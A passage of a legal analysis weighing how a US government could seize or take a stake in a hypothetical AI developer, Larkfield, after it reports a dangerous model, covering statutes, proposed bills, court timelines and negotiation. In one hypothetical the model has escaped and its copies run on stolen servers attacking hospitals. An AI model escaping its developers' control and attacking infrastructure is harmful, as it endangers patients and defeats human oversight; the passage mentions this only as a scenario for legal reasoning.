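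| Negotiated stake or accord | No law let the government acquire the shares | Larkfield agreed | *Starr International v. United States* (2017) | Weak |

Lawyers who have published on parts of this question have indicated which way they lean but have not given odds. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a robust federal system for tracking and licensing such models would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing laws, including the Defense Production Act and export controls, could achieve some of its goals. Taking a model from its owner requires more authority than licensing it, so this conclusion favours Larkfield on the first three routes. Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government if it wants an existing model on new terms, and towards the developer if the government wants a retrained one.

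*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, is more pessimistic about the developers' position. It disclaims any legal analysis and assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. That may be right about what Congress would eventually do, but it is a poor guide to what a court would do in the first month, since courts blocked Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills even though he was highly motivated.

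### A presidential order and nothing else

Larkfield would argue that the president has no power to seize a private business without a statute. The government would probably rely on his role as commander-in-chief. When a court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in April 2026, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the Pentagon, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). That argument can support a decision about what the military buys, but the Supreme Court rejected it in *Youngstown* as a basis for seizing a private business.

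The government would also cite Justice Clark on the president's authority in a grave emergency. Larkfield's own report would make the emergency easier to prove than Truman's steel shortage. But the report shows only that the model would be dangerous if somebody misused it or lost control of it. Officials would still have to explain why they couldn't leave the model on Larkfield's servers for the week or two Congress might need to pass a law.

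Larkfield's case would be much weaker if the model had already escaped. If copies were running on stolen servers and attacking hospitals, a judge might well let officials occupy the company's data centres for a few days, because several justices in 1952 left open what a president may do about an actual attack. The need to stop the copies would not so easily justify keeping the company.

### Computing power and weights

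If Larkfield already sells computing time to customers, it would have difficulty resisting a government order for that time, because the Defense Production Act clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. A very large order could stop Larkfield's next training run without changing the company's ownership or management. To challenge the order, Larkfield would have to show that officials had gone beyond setting priorities and were allocating its capacity, a power that no court has defined.

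An order for the weights would be different, because Larkfield sells the model's answers and has never sold a copy of the model. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, but the department can override that refusal. If it did, Larkfield would cite the tariff ruling and argue that a power to "allocate" materials does not clearly include a power to make a company surrender its most valuable secret. The government would answer that this Act, unlike the tariff statute, exists to compel companies.

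If officials also wanted Larkfield to train the model's refusals out of it, lawyers could raise a practical objection that jhallard suggests. Nobody fully understands how alignment training interacts with a model's intelligence, so officials could not say precisely what product they were ordering. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company should be able to tell whether it has obeyed.

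Larkfield's danger report would matter less here than on the other routes. The Act helps the president obtain things for national defence, so it suits a government that wants to use the model. If officials wanted to lock the model away, Larkfield could object that they were disguising regulation as a purchase. They would reply that the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which might be enough to defeat the objection.

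### The plant-seizure law of 1948

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act allows the president to seize a company only after it refuses or fails to fill a qualifying military order, so Larkfield's first reply to the order could decide the case. A flat refusal would meet that condition. Larkfield would do better to offer to run the model on its own servers for the armed forces, and to ask which appropriation the order relied on. A judge might still treat an evasive answer as a failure to fill the order.

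Section 18 also covers only the facilities of the company that refused an order. Many developers keep their weights in data centres owned by cloud companies. If Larkfield did, the cloud company would not have refused any order, and officials would have to send it a separate one for something it does not make. This argument is narrow, but a judge who reads statutes closely could accept it.

In 1945 an appeals court read the wartime seizure law broadly enough to cover Montgomery Ward's shops. Today's justices are less willing to read general wording broadly, though a court might well do so more readily during a war.

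### An act written for the purpose

If Congress passed a law with a capability trigger and officials followed it, both *Youngstown* and the TikTok ruling would support the government. A developer would normally dispute the model's capabilities, but Larkfield has already announced them.

Larkfield could still argue that its own danger level and the statute's threshold mean different things. A cautious company may set its top level low so that precautions start early, and it may have tested the model without the safeguards it would have when released to customers. Larkfield should publish what it tested, under what conditions, and what the model failed to do. If it announces only that the model is "critical", officials can decide for themselves what that means.

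Larkfield would have a better chance of winning compensation under *Horne*, but that chance would shrink if it trained the model after the law gave notice of a possible takeover, or if officials destroyed the weights as a hazard.

### A deal in place of a seizure

The government has moved further towards this route than towards the others. In June 2026 President Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Buntz cites a report by the news outlet NOTUS that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares.

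After Larkfield's report, officials might ask for a tenth of the company's stock and a say over when it releases models. If it hesitated, they might mention the other four routes. Larkfield could refuse and wait to be sued or seized, with the prospects described above. If it signed, its directors would have little reason to challenge the purchase later, and the AIG case shows how hard it is for shareholders to do so. The defense is therefore weak, even though the government's legal authority might also be weak.

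### Triggers that officials and legislators have proposed

No leading proposal would transfer a developer to the government automatically when a model crosses a threshold. Several contain part of such a mechanism.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. The secretary of energy would only propose options, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt one.

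Other parts of the bill would take effect sooner. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to give the department the system's weights, code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 has a similar rule. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available.

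Neither rule requires anyone to find the model dangerous first. A government that already held the weights for testing would not need to seize them later. It would only need permission to use them for another purpose, which Congress could grant with one sentence of legislation. A developer should therefore care a great deal about what these bills allow officials to do with their copy of the weights.

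The executive branch has so far created a process for making findings about models' capabilities but attached few consequences to them. Under the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump dropped it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him. The order says that nothing in its section on model deployment authorises mandatory licensing, but it also says that it creates no enforceable rights, so Larkfield could not hold a later president to the statement on licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity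 Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes that it builds significant institutional architecture.

Six technology companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, with nothing on custody or shares. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

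Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. It has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties, the costs of excessive regulation, and whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair, and Defense Secretary Hegseth is a member. Nothing reported about the charter mentions taking over a developer.

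The newest bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, comes closest to a capability trigger. It would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of such systems, and a company that tried to evade the ban would face a "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the agency could also order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, and violators could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation.

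Forfeiture could cost Larkfield more than a seizure would, because the government generally owes nothing for property it takes through lawful forfeiture. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a woman who lost her share of a car her husband had used for a crime. Larkfield could reply that a punitive forfeiture must not be excessive, and that Congress cannot punish the company for training a model before the ban existed.

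Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The bill was still in committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January. Trump could veto it, so it probably won't become law before 2029 unless something frightens both parties.

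Sanders's separate plan for public ownership does not depend on capability. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that it would give the Treasury half of any AI company with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts. A laboratory with a dangerous model but no sales would therefore not qualify.

### Weak points in a trigger

A law must tell people clearly enough what it forbids or requires. Courts apply this requirement most strictly to criminal laws. The Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that courts are more lenient with business regulation, partly because companies can study the rules and ask officials what they mean.

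The proposed definitions of superintelligence would be open to attack even under the lenient test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers AI that can match human performance "across most domains or tasks", or that people can "easily" modify to do so. It does not specify which humans or which tasks, or how much modification counts as easy. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which probably describes every chatbot on the market at some point. These phrases do little harm in a bill that orders a study. If officials used the same definitions to decide whether to take over a company, Larkfield could argue that they could choose their target first and then fit the definition to it.

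Trump's 29 September order on terminology adds another difficulty by directing agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" while keeping the old statutory definition for now. A law that allowed the seizure of "super intelligence" under that definition would cover spam filters. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition for Congress to consider, and Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public.

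Thresholds based on computing operations avoid vagueness because a developer can count the operations, but they measure the computation used in training, not what the model can do. Larkfield could point out that a model trained efficiently below the threshold may be more dangerous than one trained inefficiently above it. This argument would probably not defeat the law, since Congress may use rough measures in economic regulation, but it would help Larkfield argue that crossing the threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous.

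The NSA's threshold, by contrast, is meant to measure capability directly, but the benchmarking process is classified, and under the order officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". That secrecy is tolerable while access is voluntary. But a company that could lose its model for crossing the threshold would have a strong complaint if it had not been told what the threshold was.

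A trigger with no hearing would also be vulnerable to challenge after the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the lidar maker Hesai. But Anthropic complains in its petition, The Vanguard USA reports, that the same court later excused missing procedure as harmless. Larkfield would be especially exposed to that reasoning if it had reported the capability itself, because officials could say there was nothing left to hear. It should instead ask for a hearing on whether less drastic measures, such as on-site inspectors or a ban on release, would contain the model.

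Officials could defend the finding more easily if someone outside the agency checked it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which might itself want to use the model. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin was troubled that the official negotiating the contract had also written the risk assessment. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for independent assessments "to the extent feasible" and gives developers a formal report of their results, but it provides no appeal. If Congress said nothing about judicial review, Larkfield could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask a judge to examine the test.

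Congress could easily fix most of these faults. It could specify a published test, require a second laboratory to repeat it, give the developer a week to respond and promise compensation. A developer that lobbied for these safeguards would make the statute harder to challenge later, but it would also be much less likely to lose its model because of a flawed test.

### Days to the first ruling

Even the firms that won quickly waited about three to four weeks for a ruling, and some of those rulings had no practical effect.

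| Case | Government action | First ruling for the owners | Wait | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward | December 1944 | January 1945 | About a month | Nothing; the Army stayed until October |
| Steel mills | 8 April 1952 | 30 April 1952 | 22 days | An appeals court stayed it the same day; the owners got the mills back on day 55 |
| AIG | September 2008 | June 2015 | Almost 7 years | No damages, and an appeals court threw it out |
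| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac profit sweep | August 2012 | August 2023 | 11 years | Money for some shareholders |
| Ralls | September 2012 | July 2014 | About 21 months | A look at unclassified evidence |
| Hesai's second listing | October 2024 | August 2026 | About 22 months | A chance to respond; the company stayed on the list |
| Anthropic, California case | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 days | An injunction that held |
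| Anthropic, Washington case | 3 March 2026 | None | None by 25 September, day 206 | Nothing |

A steel mill is much the same after 55 days under government control, but officials could copy a model's weights before Larkfield's lawyers had found a judge. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary ten-gigabit network link can copy in under half an hour.

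A court could later order the government to return the weights and delete its copies, but Larkfield would have no reliable way to check that the government had complied. Copies might sit with a contractor or on classified networks that the company's lawyers may not inspect, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Officials could also have used the model to train another one or to find flaws in foreign computer systems, and deleting the weights would not undo either.

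This should make it easy for Larkfield to prove irreparable harm, but only if it asks a court for relief before the copying happens. How much warning it gets depends on how the government takes control. A presidential seizure might come with a few hours' notice or none. An order under the Defense Production Act has a delivery date, and section 18 requires an order before the president can act. A new statute gives the most time, since a company can often sue before the deadline, as TikTok did.

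A judge ruling on an emergency request would worry about both possible mistakes. Refusing to block the seizure might let the government keep a copy of the model permanently, while blocking it might leave a dangerous model with a company that could not contain it. Larkfield should offer a standstill in which the government makes no copies, Larkfield does not release or run the model, and inspectors watch the servers until a hearing. The Supreme Court did something similar in the steel case when it left the mills with the government but barred it from raising wages. Larkfield would give up some revenue, but it would be asking the judge for far less than an order that the government withdraw.

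It should not try to move or hide the weights. Officials would cite that as proof that they had to act without notice.

### Warnings as evidence

AI companies have told the public for years that their technology could be catastrophic. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, so the government could introduce Larkfield's blog posts and its chief executive's interviews as evidence. The First Amendment would not keep them out, because the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use protected speech as evidence of motive.

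This has begun to happen in a think tank brief against rehearing Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026). The court had already used Anthropic's openness about its training against the company. Judge Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

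Supporters of a takeover also cite the companies' warnings. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) opens with a threshold it attributes to Anthropic, under which regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", members of Congress cited such warnings in calls to pause or ban advanced development. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that total state control depends partly on how governments perceive the risk. The companies have considerable influence over that perception.

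Larkfield could answer that most of these statements are about AI in general and call for rules that apply to every developer. A company that says nobody should build a certain system has not conceded that the army should have it. Larkfield's reports could even help its case, because they show that it tests its models and discloses the results, which is some evidence that the government can leave the model with the company. A judge would probably find this more persuasive if Larkfield had also delayed the release even though the delay hurt its business.

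A finding about a specific model is much harder to explain away than a chief executive's essay. If such reports led to seizures, developers would have a reason to test less or to raise the thresholds at which they call a model dangerous, and the government would learn about dangerous models later. Developers may soon be required to report incidents, however. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Clayton's group is considering such a requirement and quotes his view of a developer whose AI hacks a website: "If your product does that, you are responsible." Larkfield would want any reporting law to limit what officials may do with the reports, because otherwise the government could use Larkfield's own reports as evidence against it.

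### What a lawsuit is worth in a negotiation

Most of these disputes would probably end in a negotiated agreement, and Larkfield could get better terms by suing, even if it might lose the case. Ralls never got its wind farms back, but it got to choose the buyer. Anthropic learned only after suing why the Pentagon considered it a risk.

The government's need for Larkfield's staff also gives the company some leverage. jhallard argues that a captured copy of a model falls behind the frontier within about three months, and that only the people who built it can keep it at the frontier. Those people are often rich, committed to a cause and free to leave, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In the essay's hypothetical scenario, a compelled project takes twice as long as usual, senior researchers resign, investors become alarmed, and the government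 ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

The part about staff is plausible, though it rests on one insider's experience. The prediction about investors has been wrong so far, since Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while it was fighting the Pentagon. But that dispute is not a close comparison, because the government left Anthropic's weights and data centres alone and Judge Lin had blocked the widest measures within a month. A three-month lead also wouldn't matter to officials who wanted the model for one operation next week, or who only wanted to keep it from everyone else.

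Larkfield's bargaining position would be strongest before it handed anything over. It could offer to settle quickly in return for supervised access on its own servers instead of giving the government a copy of the model, a written limit on what officials may do with the results, an end date for the arrangement, and payment. Once the government had the weights, Larkfield could still bargain over money and its next model. Its position would also be weaker if two competitors had models nearly as good and had already accepted the government's terms, because officials would have less need to avoid a lawsuit.
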